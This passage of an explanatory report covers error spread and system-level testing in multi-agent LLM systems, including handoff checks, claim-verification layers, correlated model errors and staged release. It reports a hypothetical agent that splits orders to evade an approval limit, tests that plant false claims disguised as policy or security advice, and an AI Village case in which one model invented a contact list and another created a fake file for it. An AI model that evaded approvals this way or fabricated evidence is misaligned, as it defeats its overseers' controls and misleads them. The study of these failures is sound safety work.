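| Result | No checks | Final check only | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

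Checks at each handoff made a very large difference. The comparison with the final check is less fair than it looks, because the final check could only flag errors and no agent came after it to correct them. A final check that held back the report, or returned it to the researcher with the right figures, might have done much better.

The first of the three handoff checks caught 75.4 percent of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9 percent. Singh and Pawar therefore advise designers to invest in the first one. But they never ran the pipeline with only that check, and catching an error did not always remove it. The check told the next agent to use a corrected figure, and the agent often failed to do so:

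| Check after | Errors in the text it read | Errors it caught | Share of those present that it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | about 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | about 74% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | about 43% |

The last column depends on the other percentages all being shares of the 346 errors, as their margins of error suggest. If so, the second check was nearly as good as the first. It mostly caught errors that the first check had already flagged and the analyst had kept. The number of errors fell much more after the second check than after the first, so a pipeline with only the first check might do considerably worse than 16.2 percent.

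The experiment also favours early checks because every error entered before the first check. If the analyst had made an arithmetic mistake, only the later checks could have caught it.

Singh and Pawar multiply the three checks' failure rates, 24.6, 48.3 and 89.3 percent, to predict that 10.6 percent of errors will survive. This calculation assumes that the checks are independent, but 23.1 percent of errors escaped all three because an error that got past the first usually got past the others too. Only 16.2 percent reached the final report, presumably because agents dropped some of the errors that no check had caught.

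### What the handoff checks cost

The checks used no language model and added about 0.9 seconds in total. Only one of their 266 interventions was a false alarm, so they rarely blocked true claims. But they were this fast and precise only because they had the right answers to compare against. In a real pipeline, a check would have to find the correct figure in the filings, and it would sometimes fail.

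The quality score fell from 4.44 with a final check to 3.93 with checks at each handoff. Singh and Pawar trace this mainly to 87 of the 266 interventions, in which the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent didn't include the right one. Checking at each handoff may have lowered quality by less than these scores suggest. The final check couldn't change the report, so the score with it should have matched the 4.16 for no checks, and the difference of 0.28 must come from something else. The score also measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report about a cost increase that never happened could score better than an accurate report with a missing number.

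The study covers one subject and one four-agent chain, and the agents used GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old. Newer models may catch more errors. Qwen3.5, the strongest model Singh and Pawar tested as a detector, caught 87.0 percent of errors in the researcher's output without reference values. It found 98 percent of the altered percentages but 86 percent of the altered dollar amounts, which were more often plausible. They did not test changes to dollar amounts of less than 15 percent, which would be harder to notice.

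### Following every claim

Xie and colleagues built a more general defence, a layer between agents that inspects each message. A language model splits the message into single claims, and a smaller model compares each one with a record of confirmed claims. If a claim follows from the record, the layer passes it on. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer returns the message with the conflicting evidence for the sender to rewrite. If a limited number of rewrites fail, the layer removes the claim.

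Many claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it. Xie and colleagues tried three settings for handling these claims. The fastest setting passes them on with a warning label. The balanced setting looks them up in a knowledge base if they come from a hub, such as an agent that combines others' work. The strict setting looks them all up.

They tested the layer on three systems (a chain, a star and a mesh) by planting false claims. Some were plain statements and others were disguised as company policy or urgent security advice. "Success" in the table means the false claim did not affect the final product.

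| Defence | Success rate | Time per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own output | 0.32 | 101 seconds | 13,212 |
| Fast | 0.89 | 150 seconds | 20,789 |
| Balanced | 0.93 | 179 seconds | 30,947 |
| Strict | 0.94 | 215 seconds | 56,314 |

The improvement from 0.32 to 0.89 is large, but 0.32 is roughly what the same three systems scored with no defence. They avoided the false claim in about 32 percent of those runs on average, mainly because plain statements of it usually failed anyway. Self-review stopped only about 6 percent of the disguised claims.

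The balanced setting did almost as well as the strict one while using little more than half as many tokens. In the star, where hubs matter most, the average success rate was 76 percent with the fast setting, 86 percent with the balanced one and 85 percent with the strict one. Looking up the hub's claims raised the success rate, but also looking up the other agents' claims brought no measurable gain. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that an agent's place in the network can matter more than how many claims are checked.

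No setting was reliable in every case. When agents in the star network answered general-knowledge questions, the strict setting stopped only 45 percent of false claims disguised as security advice, while the fast setting stopped 82.5 percent. Xie and colleagues suggest that how a framework routes messages affects the result.

They also removed parts of the strict version to see which mattered. Success was 40.0 percent when the layer judged whole messages instead of single claims, and 14.4 percent when it did not screen or verify them. When it found false claims but let them through, success was 3.1 percent, compared with 2.2 percent with no defence. Detecting errors without correcting them made almost no difference, as with Singh and Pawar's final check.

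### When agents need more links than is safe

Designers could also limit spread by letting agents read fewer messages, but agents may need those messages to find the right answer. Niu and colleagues prove that in some networks, no arrangement of links can satisfy both requirements.

In this calculation, each agent has its own opinion, reads one from each neighbour, and accepts the majority view. If every opinion has an independent 65 percent chance of being right, an agent with two neighbours accepts the right view about 72 percent of the time. It needs 16 neighbours to reach 90 percent.

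Each link also gives errors another way to spread. Suppose an affected agent exposes each neighbour to its error 0.12 times on average before it accepts a correction, and each exposure leads to adoption with probability q. If every agent has k neighbours, R is 0.12 × q × k. If some agents have more than k neighbours and none has fewer, R is at least that high, because the spectral radius is at least the smallest number of neighbours. So if every agent has at least 16 neighbours, R is at least 1.92q, which is below one only if q is less than about 0.52.

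For a network of 32 agents, this gives three different outcomes:

| Chance of adoption per exposure (q) | R with 16 neighbours each | Can a network be both accurate and below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | Yes, even if every agent reads every other |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | Yes, with 16 to 24 neighbours each |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | No |

A designer who faces the last case can still add checks. By the herd immunity formula, the share of agents that need protection is 1 − 1/1.28, or about 22 percent. Protecting a quarter of the agents would lower q from 2/3 to 1/2 on average, and R to 0.96. The formula works best for networks like this one, with many similar agents, links in both directions and no hub.

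The proof is sound, but its assumptions limit how well it applies to real systems. If each sender has a fixed amount of exposure to divide among its readers, extra links don't raise R, and the conflict disappears. The opinions also may not be independent, especially if all the agents use the same model. Extra votes would then improve accuracy less, and 16 neighbours might not be enough.

The two halves of the argument also describe different agents. In the voting half, one false message among 17 opinions seldom changes the result, but in the spreading half, a single exposure can be enough to make an agent adopt the error, whatever its other neighbours say. An agent that followed the majority would resist an isolated error much better than the calculation of R assumes, although it would be vulnerable once many neighbours had adopted the error. Niu and colleagues' experiment with real models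 measured only the spread, so it does not show whether this conflict occurs in practice.

### Coverage or position?

What worked for Singh and Pawar and for Xie and colleagues is better described as a check at a point every path must cross than as herd immunity, in which the share of protected members determines whether an error spreads. In a chain, a reliable check at one handoff protects every later agent from earlier errors, even if none of those agents has its own check. In a star, a check on everything the hub sends does the same for the outer agents, which fits the finding that errors planted in an outer agent seldom got past the hub.

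It also leads designers to more useful questions: which errors start before the check, what information the check can use, and whether it can stop a message or only flag it. Knowing the percentage of agents that check messages doesn't answer these questions. If a system relies on a single check, however, nothing later will stop an error that gets past it. Adding another check later in the chain is worthwhile if the checks fail for different reasons.

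A mesh has no such single point, because any agent can send an error directly to all the others. A designer must then check most messages, reduce the number of links, or make enough agents resistant. The formula gives roughly how many resistant agents are needed.

Both ideas apply to a shared memory. Every record has to be saved before another agent can read it, so one check at that point covers them all. In the earlier example, each faulty record led to 1.2 new ones, so a check that rejected more than a sixth of faulty records would bring R below the threshold of one. If it rejected a third, R would be 0.8, and each faulty record already in the memory would still lead to four more on average before the error died out.

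## Which risks do tests of single agents miss?

The checks in the previous section guard against errors that one agent passes to another. A system can also fail without such errors, if its agents all make the same mistake or make decisions that are sensible individually but conflict. Testing each agent alone may not reveal these failures.

A *system-level risk* is a possible failure of a system of agents that nobody can infer from tests of each agent alone. To prove such risks exist, it's enough to find two systems that fail at different rates even though their agents get identical results on individual tests.

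### One set of test scores, several failure rates

Suppose five agents answer yes-or-no questions and the system reports the majority's answer. Tested alone, each agent is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that three or more are wrong on the same question is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or about 0.9 percent

Now suppose that half of each agent's errors come from a shared cause, such as a misleading document that all five read. This cause makes every agent wrong on 5 percent of questions. On the other 95 percent, each agent errs independently with probability 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053, so its overall error rate is still 10 percent. The majority is now wrong on about 5.1 percent of questions, nearly all of them because of the shared cause. The system fails six times as often as it would if all errors were independent, although each agent's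 test score is the same.

This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several agents fail together because they share a model, a source or an input, with no error passing between them.

Testing the agents in pairs wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose instead that all the errors fall on a hard 19 percent of questions, where each agent independently has a 53 percent chance of being wrong. Any two agents then err together exactly as often as they do with the shared cause, but the majority does twice as badly:

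| Source of errors | One agent wrong | Two given agents both wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Half from a shared cause | 10% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| All on hard questions | 10% | 5.3% | 10.4% |

If errors are independent, adding agents reduces the majority's error rate towards zero. With the shared cause, the rate can't fall below 5 percent, because the extra agents fail along with the rest. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) derives a lower limit of this kind and notes that it can't be calculated from the correlation between pairs of agents alone.

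The way a system combines answers affects how often it fails, even when errors are independent. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine agents that either vote directly or report to three leads, each of which passes on the majority answer of three agents. If each agent is wrong 10 percent of the time, the direct vote fails on about 0.09 percent of questions and the two-stage vote on 0.23 percent. Four wrong votes can make the two-stage vote fail if two groups contain two each.

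*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested a vote among three models that extracted official hazard statements for chemicals. On substances with several statements, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69, and a small Qwen model failed in 30 of 70. The vote failed once. It protected the system from the weaker models' errors but wasn't clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone.

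That one failure happened because a call to Gemini didn't go through. The rule for combining answers then required the two remaining models to agree, and Qwen had left out a statement. Testing how well each model reads the page wouldn't have revealed this weakness, so developers need to test the combining rule too. The test covered only nine substances, so it can't show how common such failures are.

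### Why a shared cause looks like contagion

Five agents in a chain might all read the same brief, which gives a wrong exchange rate. Each uses the wrong rate in turn, so in the log the error seems to travel down the chain. A researcher who attributed each later use to the previous agent would count four adoptions from four handoffs.

But if somebody corrected the first agent's output, the other four could still take the wrong rate from the brief. In that case, no agent's error has caused another's, so the reproduction number R would be zero however many agents the brief misled. Mistaking this for contagion also leads to the wrong remedy, since removing links between the agents would not help, while correcting the brief would fix all five.

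Researchers who study social networks have the same difficulty. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) ask why Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Ian may be following Joey's example. The two may have become friends because they both enjoy taking risks. Or the bridge may be collapsing, making it safer to jump than to stay. Stopping Joey would help stop Ian only if Joey's behaviour influences Ian's.

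Shalizi and Thomas prove that observation alone generally can't separate influence between friends from a hidden similarity between them. If Joey and Ian are friends, Joey's past behaviour gives information about his own taste for risk and, because friends tend to be alike, about Ian's too. Joey's behaviour can therefore predict what Ian will do later even if Joey has no influence on him, so knowing who acted first doesn't solve the problem.

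*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that connected people often share surroundings that affect them both. Agents can have similar weaknesses as well as shared surroundings if a designer builds them on the same model and gives them the same documents to read.

### Planting an error in one agent

Researchers can rarely hold Joey back, but they can easily change one agent's output. Suppose agent B reads agent A's work, and both are wrong in the same 10 of every 100 runs. B might always copy A, or both might rely on the same faulty source. The table shows what each explanation predicts:

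| Runs in which B is wrong | If B always copies A | If both rely on the source |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| A new error planted in A's output in every run | 100 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| A's output corrected whenever it is wrong | 0 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

The first row can't distinguish the explanations, but either of the others can. The researcher must plant the error only in A's output, because an error in the shared source would reach B directly, and B's mistake would no longer show that it had copied A.

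Real results will often lie between these extremes, and the two causes can reinforce each other. B may be more likely to accept a mistake that it was already prone to make, perhaps because it runs on the same model as A. If so, planting an arbitrary error could overstate B's resistance to the mistakes A naturally makes. The third row of the table avoids this problem because it uses errors that A actually made.

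A system can get a perfect score on this kind of test and still be vulnerable to a common cause, which makes several agents err at once. If the five voting agents never read one another's answers, an error planted in one will never spread to the others, but their majority will still be wrong 5.1 percent of the time. In the REPA experiments described earlier, an error in the shared input did several times as much damage as one given to a single agent.

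### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A designer might try to avoid common-cause failures by using models from several companies. This helps only if those models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same answer 60 percent of the time. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On the other, which covered 349 models, they chose the same answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

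Models from the same company agreed more often than others, by 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller one. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent:

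CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A CAPA of 0 means the agents agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 is the maximum. In the five-agent vote, two agents with independent errors would agree on 82 percent of questions, because both are right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent. With the shared cause, they agree on about 90.5 percent. If we count only their final answers, CAPA is (0.905 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ 0.47.

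Shared mistakes also weaken checks by other agents. When Goel, Strüber and colleagues had models mark one another's answers without an answer key, the judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. A reviewer agent may therefore do well on a general test of error detection but miss many of its teammates' errors.

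### How much does question difficulty explain?

Two models may fail on the same questions only because those questions are hard. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for this.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, analysed records from 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median CAPA was 0.498, close to the value in the worked vote. Zinner used a statistical model to estimate how hard each question was and how well it separated strong models from weak ones. With both accounted for, the median correlation between two models' errors was −0.018, which suggests that difficulty explained most of their tendency to fail together.

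Adjusting for difficulty doesn't account for the whole fall from 0.498 to −0.018, because the two numbers come from different measures. Only about 4 percent of possible model pairs had enough questions in common to compare. When Zinner gave 1,500 new questions to ten model services, a small positive correlation of 0.068 remained between models from different families.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reached a similar result in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using the same kinds of leaderboard data as Kim and colleagues. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) Allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the correlations between models and made some slightly negative.

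But Jo and colleagues show that this adjustment can hide real similarity. A researcher usually has to estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard, and the adjustment will remove the evidence of the blind spot. When the analysis included only OpenAI models, those models seemed unrelated. Their similarity appeared once Jo and colleagues added other companies' models for comparison.

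These findings conflict less than the numbers make it seem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain why *stronger* models are more alike. Difficulty could still explain much of the overall level of agreement.

The studies differ on how much the company behind a model matters. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, whereas the groups of similar models that Zinner identified had almost no relation to company. Kim and colleagues' result deserves more weight because it passed peer review at a major machine learning conference, while Zinner's study is self-published and its public files lack the data needed to repeat the full analysis. But even in Kim and colleagues' data the company effect is small, so on either study's results, buying models from different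 companies gives little protection against shared errors.

Adjusting for difficulty can mislead someone who wants to know how often a vote will fail. In the last row of the earlier table, the agents' errors are independent once we know which questions are hard, so a perfect adjustment would give a correlation of zero. The majority is still wrong 10.4 percent of the time, slightly more often than a single agent.

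*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 models on estimating unfamiliar quantities. For a given question, the errors of agents built on the same model were almost uncorrelated. But averaging 30 agents' answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 percent, because the agents tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions, and averaging can't remove a shared error. If each answer had been as likely to be too high as too low, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent.

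Three rounds of debate among the agents reduced the disagreement within teams by 93 percent but left their shared error unchanged. Teams that mixed models of similar accuracy did 6.6 percent better than teams built on one of those models, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. The models were fairly small, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest current ones.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar limit for legal questions. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model alone. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

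Separating question difficulty from other causes of shared errors helps in choosing a remedy. If several models share a flaw from similar training, replacing one of them may help. If a question is hard for every available model, the system probably needs better information or a more capable model.

### Failures with no false claim to trace

Some systems fail even though every agent makes true statements and does its job. The MAST taxonomy, for example, has a category of failures for misalignment between agents. R can't measure these failures, because there is no false claim for an agent to adopt.

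*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of two driving agents that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One had learned the American convention of pulling over to the right, and the other an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Either convention works when every driver follows it, but together the two agents failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for agents without this specialised training.

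Agents may also have conflicting goals. Suppose one agent is told to cut costs and switches off idle servers, while another is told to keep response times low and switches them back on. Each passes its own test, but together they waste effort and may disrupt the service. Hammond and colleagues point out that even agents that faithfully serve their users can conflict if the users want different things.

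Competition for a shared resource can cause failure even when all the agents are identical. If a lake's fish stock can replace 100 tonnes a year, one agent that catches 30 tonnes a year does no harm, but five such agents will take 150 tonnes and eventually empty the lake. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which groups of agents had to share fish, pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. Even with the most advanced models tested, the resource survived in only 54 percent of runs.

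*Feedback loops* arise when agents keep responding to one another. Suppose one seller's software always charges 25 percent more than a rival, and the rival's software always charges 1 percent less than the first seller. Either rule gives a stable price when the competitor's price is fixed, but together they multiply the price by 1.25 × 0.99 ≈ 1.24 in every round, so a $50 book would cost more than $24 million after about 60 rounds. In 2011, a similar loop between two pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million.

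Loops like this can move too fast for people to intervene. Hammond and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later research concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash but didn't start it. These examples involve much simpler software than today's agents, and the driving and resource tests were simulations. They are therefore better evidence of how such failures happen than of how often they will happen.

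Agents can also fail to check something because another agent seems to be responsible for it. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 90 percent of errors when tested alone. If they work independently and check everything, 1 percent of errors get past both. If each checks a random half of the work because its instructions mention a second reviewer, each catches 45 percent, and about 30 percent of errors get past both. A single reviewer that checked everything would miss 10 percent.

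*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs and found that agreement without verification was one of the three most common specific problems. This doesn't prove the agents were relying on one another to check, and because the sample includes only failed runs, it can't show how often such agreement does harm.

*POIROT* (2026) gives more direct evidence that agents can make one another's judgement worse. It asked committees of agents to identify which part of a system had caused a failure. When the agents read one another's assessments before voting, they agreed more in all nine configurations tested, but they tended to choose the most conspicuous component instead of the one at fault. In tests on a system of trading agents, sharing assessments changed about half of the committee's verdicts from right to wrong and corrected none.

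## How can a whole system be tested for risks of its own?

Agents that pass every individual test can still fail together, so organisations need to test the whole system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, advise assembling all the agents in their intended configuration, then letting them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the work and released it as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute.

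Tests of this kind take a lot of effort and have no standard method. An evaluator can reduce the work by starting with less demanding methods that show where to look.

A factory might plan each month's production with five agents. A forecaster reads a sales report and predicts demand. A buyer uses the forecast to order materials, and a planner uses it to schedule production. A shipper books lorries to match the schedule. A reviewer then reads the buyer's, planner's and shipper's plans and approves or stops them. The system saves approved plans, and the forecaster consults them the following month. The first four roles follow an example in an earlier report from the same institute, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025).

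### Finding hazards before any run

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for analysing a system on paper to find dangerous interactions. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it for safety-critical systems. It suits groups of agents because it doesn't assume that a part must break before an accident can happen. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that other industries have long recognised that hazards can arise between components that have not failed.

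*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) takes the four steps of STPA from the method's handbook. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. For the factory, a loss might be $500,000 spent on materials that nobody needs. The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. The third is to look for *unsafe control actions*, and the fourth is to work out how each one could happen.

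A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

| Problem with the action | Example in the factory | Rule that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | The reviewer fails to stop an order for ten times the usual amount | Software holds any order above three times the usual amount |
| It causes harm | The reviewer approves plans that use two different forecasts | All plans must use the same version of the forecast |
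| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The buyer sends an order before the reviewer approves it | The ordering tool requires an approval code |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | A hold on orders ends before the forecaster corrects a figure | Only a corrected forecast can end the hold |

Each row also suggests a test. For example, an evaluator could tell the buyer that a supplier's offer ends in an hour and see whether the buyer orders without approval. This failure involves no false claim, so an evaluator who only planted errors would miss it.

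*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a small system that uses a language model to help engineers with safety analysis. Its controllers are the model, a layer that validates the output, a voting procedure, a gate that controls when a report can leave the system, and an on-call engineer. The hazards include three that testing the model alone would not reveal: a call to the model that leaves no record, instructions that change between runs, and a report that is emailed with unresolved validation errors.

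In *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University says that security testers of generative AI systems tend to attack the model instead of the whole system, and don't connect their findings to real-world harm.

STPA doesn't estimate how likely a failure is, and it covers only the actions the analyst thinks of. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report describes an imaginary retailer where one agent tries to keep products in stock and another tries to limit the money tied up in them. When the second agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The approval step would look like a safeguard on a diagram, so the evaluator has to run the agents to find out whether they will get around it.

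### Does the system do better than one agent?

An evaluator should first compare the system with a single agent that has the same tools and computing budget. Otherwise the evaluator can't tell whether failures come from how the agents work together or from the difficulty of the task.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without checking them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator that directed the other agents and checked their work, decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and debate. The current version covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, 180 of them on the four benchmarks with the larger samples.

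The results depended heavily on the task. Central coordination raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, but lowered it on planning tasks in the game Minecraft from 56.8 to 28.2 percent. The table shows averages over all six benchmarks. The failure ratios are calculated from the success rates.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Failure rate divided by single agent's | "Trace-level" error amplification |
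|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim, Gu and colleagues write that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while central coordination limits this to 4.4 times. These figures are not reproduction numbers (R), because the independent agents never read one another's messages and so have an R of zero.

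The single agent failed on 53.4 percent of tasks, so no team could fail even twice as often. The figure of 17.2 therefore does not mean that the teams failed 17 times as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a more general limit. If agents make errors independently and any one error spoils the result, a team of n agents fails at most n times as often as one agent.

Kim, Gu and colleagues define trace-level amplification as the extra work caused by coordination failures between agents, and estimate it from the text the agents produce. This definition is hard to reconcile with their results, because independent agents have the highest amplification but no reported coordination failures. In their statistical model, amplification also had no significant overall effect on success once they accounted for other measures.

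The ordinary failure ratio, which is a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, is more useful to a designer. Independent agents failed 18 percent more often than a single agent, and the other teams failed about as often as a single agent. The paper gives a range of roughly 1.1 to 1.3 for this ratio, but its average success rates imply values below that range for three of the four teams.

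Individual comparisons are much less certain than these averages. On two of the benchmarks, each combination was tested on only 20 tasks, which typically leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The best-supported finding was that teams help less when a single agent already does well. The gains from using a team tended to disappear when a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 percent of tasks. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can do more alone, so a designer should repeat the comparison before choosing a team.

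To explain a difference from the baseline, an evaluator needs a record of what each agent did. *MASEval* (2026) provides software that collects such records from systems built with different frameworks. According to the paper, Inspect AI, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI safety institute, has no built-in way to represent several cooperating agents. With the records, an evaluator can see which agents received an error, but still needs a rule for deciding which of them adopted it.

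### Several things going wrong at once

Ordinary tasks may never strain a system much. Reid and colleagues (2026) recommend tests in which agents become unavailable, replies arrive late, tools give contradictory results and intermediate outputs have errors. The evaluator then measures whether the system contains each fault, makes it worse or recovers from it.

Faults that do little harm separately may do a lot together. Suppose the factory's reviewer misses 5 percent of faulty plans on a normal day, but 30 percent when it has ten times as many plans to read. A busy day does no harm if the plans are correct, and a wrong sales report does limited harm on a normal day. If the wrong report arrives on a busy day, the reviewer misses six times as large a share of the faulty plans.

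An evaluator could vary four conditions in the factory: the workload, the sales report, the saved plans and the agents' tools. If each is either normal or faulty, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, few enough to test them all. The tests of saved plans should cover several months in a row, to see whether an old mistake returns after somebody has corrected it.

Stress tests can also show whether a supposed remedy works. In Chen and colleagues' tests, retrying failed to repair faults such as a wrong number in the context and delayed their detection.

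Financial regulators face a similar problem. A bank may fail because another bank can't repay it, or many banks may fail together because they hold the same assets. DebtRank, a measure that Stefano Battiston and colleagues introduced in 2012, estimates how much of a financial network's value is at risk when one or more banks get into trouble. It starts with the initial losses, passes part of them on to the banks' lenders, then to those lenders' own lenders, and so on. Each bank passes on distress only once, so a loop of loans can't generate losses forever. The final figure weights each bank's distress by its economic importance.

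The main lesson for agents is to count the losses an error causes as well as the number of agents that adopt it. An error that reaches three agents writing internal summaries may matter less than one that reaches only the agent that spends money. DebtRank can also start with small shocks to many banks, and an evaluator should similarly test a wrong document that all the agents read. But while a loan has a known value, an evaluator has to measure how readily each agent passes on an error, and this may vary with the error.

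### From six agents to thousands

In a simulation, real agents can interact in an artificial environment for a long time without real consequences. In a 2025 report, Reid and colleagues treat simulation as the main way to test a system before release, and suggest adding agents to see whether behaviour changes suddenly. Most of the experiments on error spread described so far used fewer than ten agents, so their results may not hold for much larger systems.

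A test with six agents can't show whether an error that reaches the other five would stop there or spread to 500 in a larger system.

Rare events also become common in large systems. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of making a mistake that spreads widely, a system of six will have one about every four and a half years, and a system of 5,000 will have one every two days.

Kim, Gu and colleagues found that the number of turns rose much faster than the number of agents. Their fitted curve predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. The same curve would give around 400,000 for a thousand, so a large system would also need a different arrangement, perhaps small teams linked by a few hubs. A test of one small team would not show what the hubs do.

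Even a trend within small systems can reverse as agents are added. In the same study, performance with the model Gemini 2.0 Flash improved up to seven agents and then got worse. Someone who stopped testing at seven might have concluded that more agents are always better.

Some risks may appear only at scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes tests by Microsoft that found several such risks, including "agent worms" that spread from one agent to another, amplification of false information, and attacks that pass unnoticed through chains of agents.

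A larger simulation isn't necessarily more realistic, though. Reid and colleagues (2026) warn that the number of possible situations grows so quickly with the number of agents that evaluators have to simplify, which leaves a wide gap between the test and real use. A cautious evaluator could test 5, 10, 20 and then 40 agents, writing down a prediction before each increase. A wrong prediction would reveal a problem while the system is still fairly small. A run of correct predictions would give some support for the next step, but not for a jump to thousands of agents.

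### Releasing the system in stages

Reid and colleagues' 2025 report recommends four stages: simple simulations, a realistic but isolated test environment, a limited pilot with extra human oversight, and full release with monitoring. If one stage's results don't fit the previous stage's, the organisation should find out why before it continues. The pilot can be misleading because the people supervising it may fix coordination problems that would cause harm later. An organisation could check for this by gradually reducing the extra supervision before full release.

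Some problems may escape every earlier test and come to light only in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, gives the example of an agent that relies on outdated information. It also finds that systematic tests of agents' reliability are limited and not standardised, and that there is little evidence yet on whether agents will fail together.

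Monitoring is easier if every message and file carries a record of its *provenance*, meaning who created it and from what evidence. A 2025 case in Reid and colleagues' 2026 report shows why. Four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment, were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When Claude Sonnet was asked to look up the list, it created an empty file named after it. The agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

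A provenance label would have shown that Sonnet created the file without a source. That might have ended the search sooner, but nobody has rerun the experiment with labels. The agents came from more than one company, so mixing models was not enough to prevent the mistake.

People who monitor agents need testing too. In a 2026 report, Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors in work sent to human reviewers for approval, then comparing how many they catch at their usual pace and with plenty of time. The difference shows how much the workload weakens their oversight. Reviewers also need the authority to stop agents and undo their actions.

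Incident reports could reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. But the main public databases mostly contain harms that had already become public, and companies rarely report the subtler failures they find internally. The databases also can't show how often a failure happens, because they don't record the cases where nothing went wrong.

A single organisation can carry out all these stages only if it controls every agent. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report separates this case from two harder ones, where agents from several organisations interact under shared rules, or strangers' agents interact on the open internet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that detecting and limiting compounding failures across such systems will require measures that no party can implement alone. Neither document sets out a test that a system must pass.

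### What 300 successful runs can show

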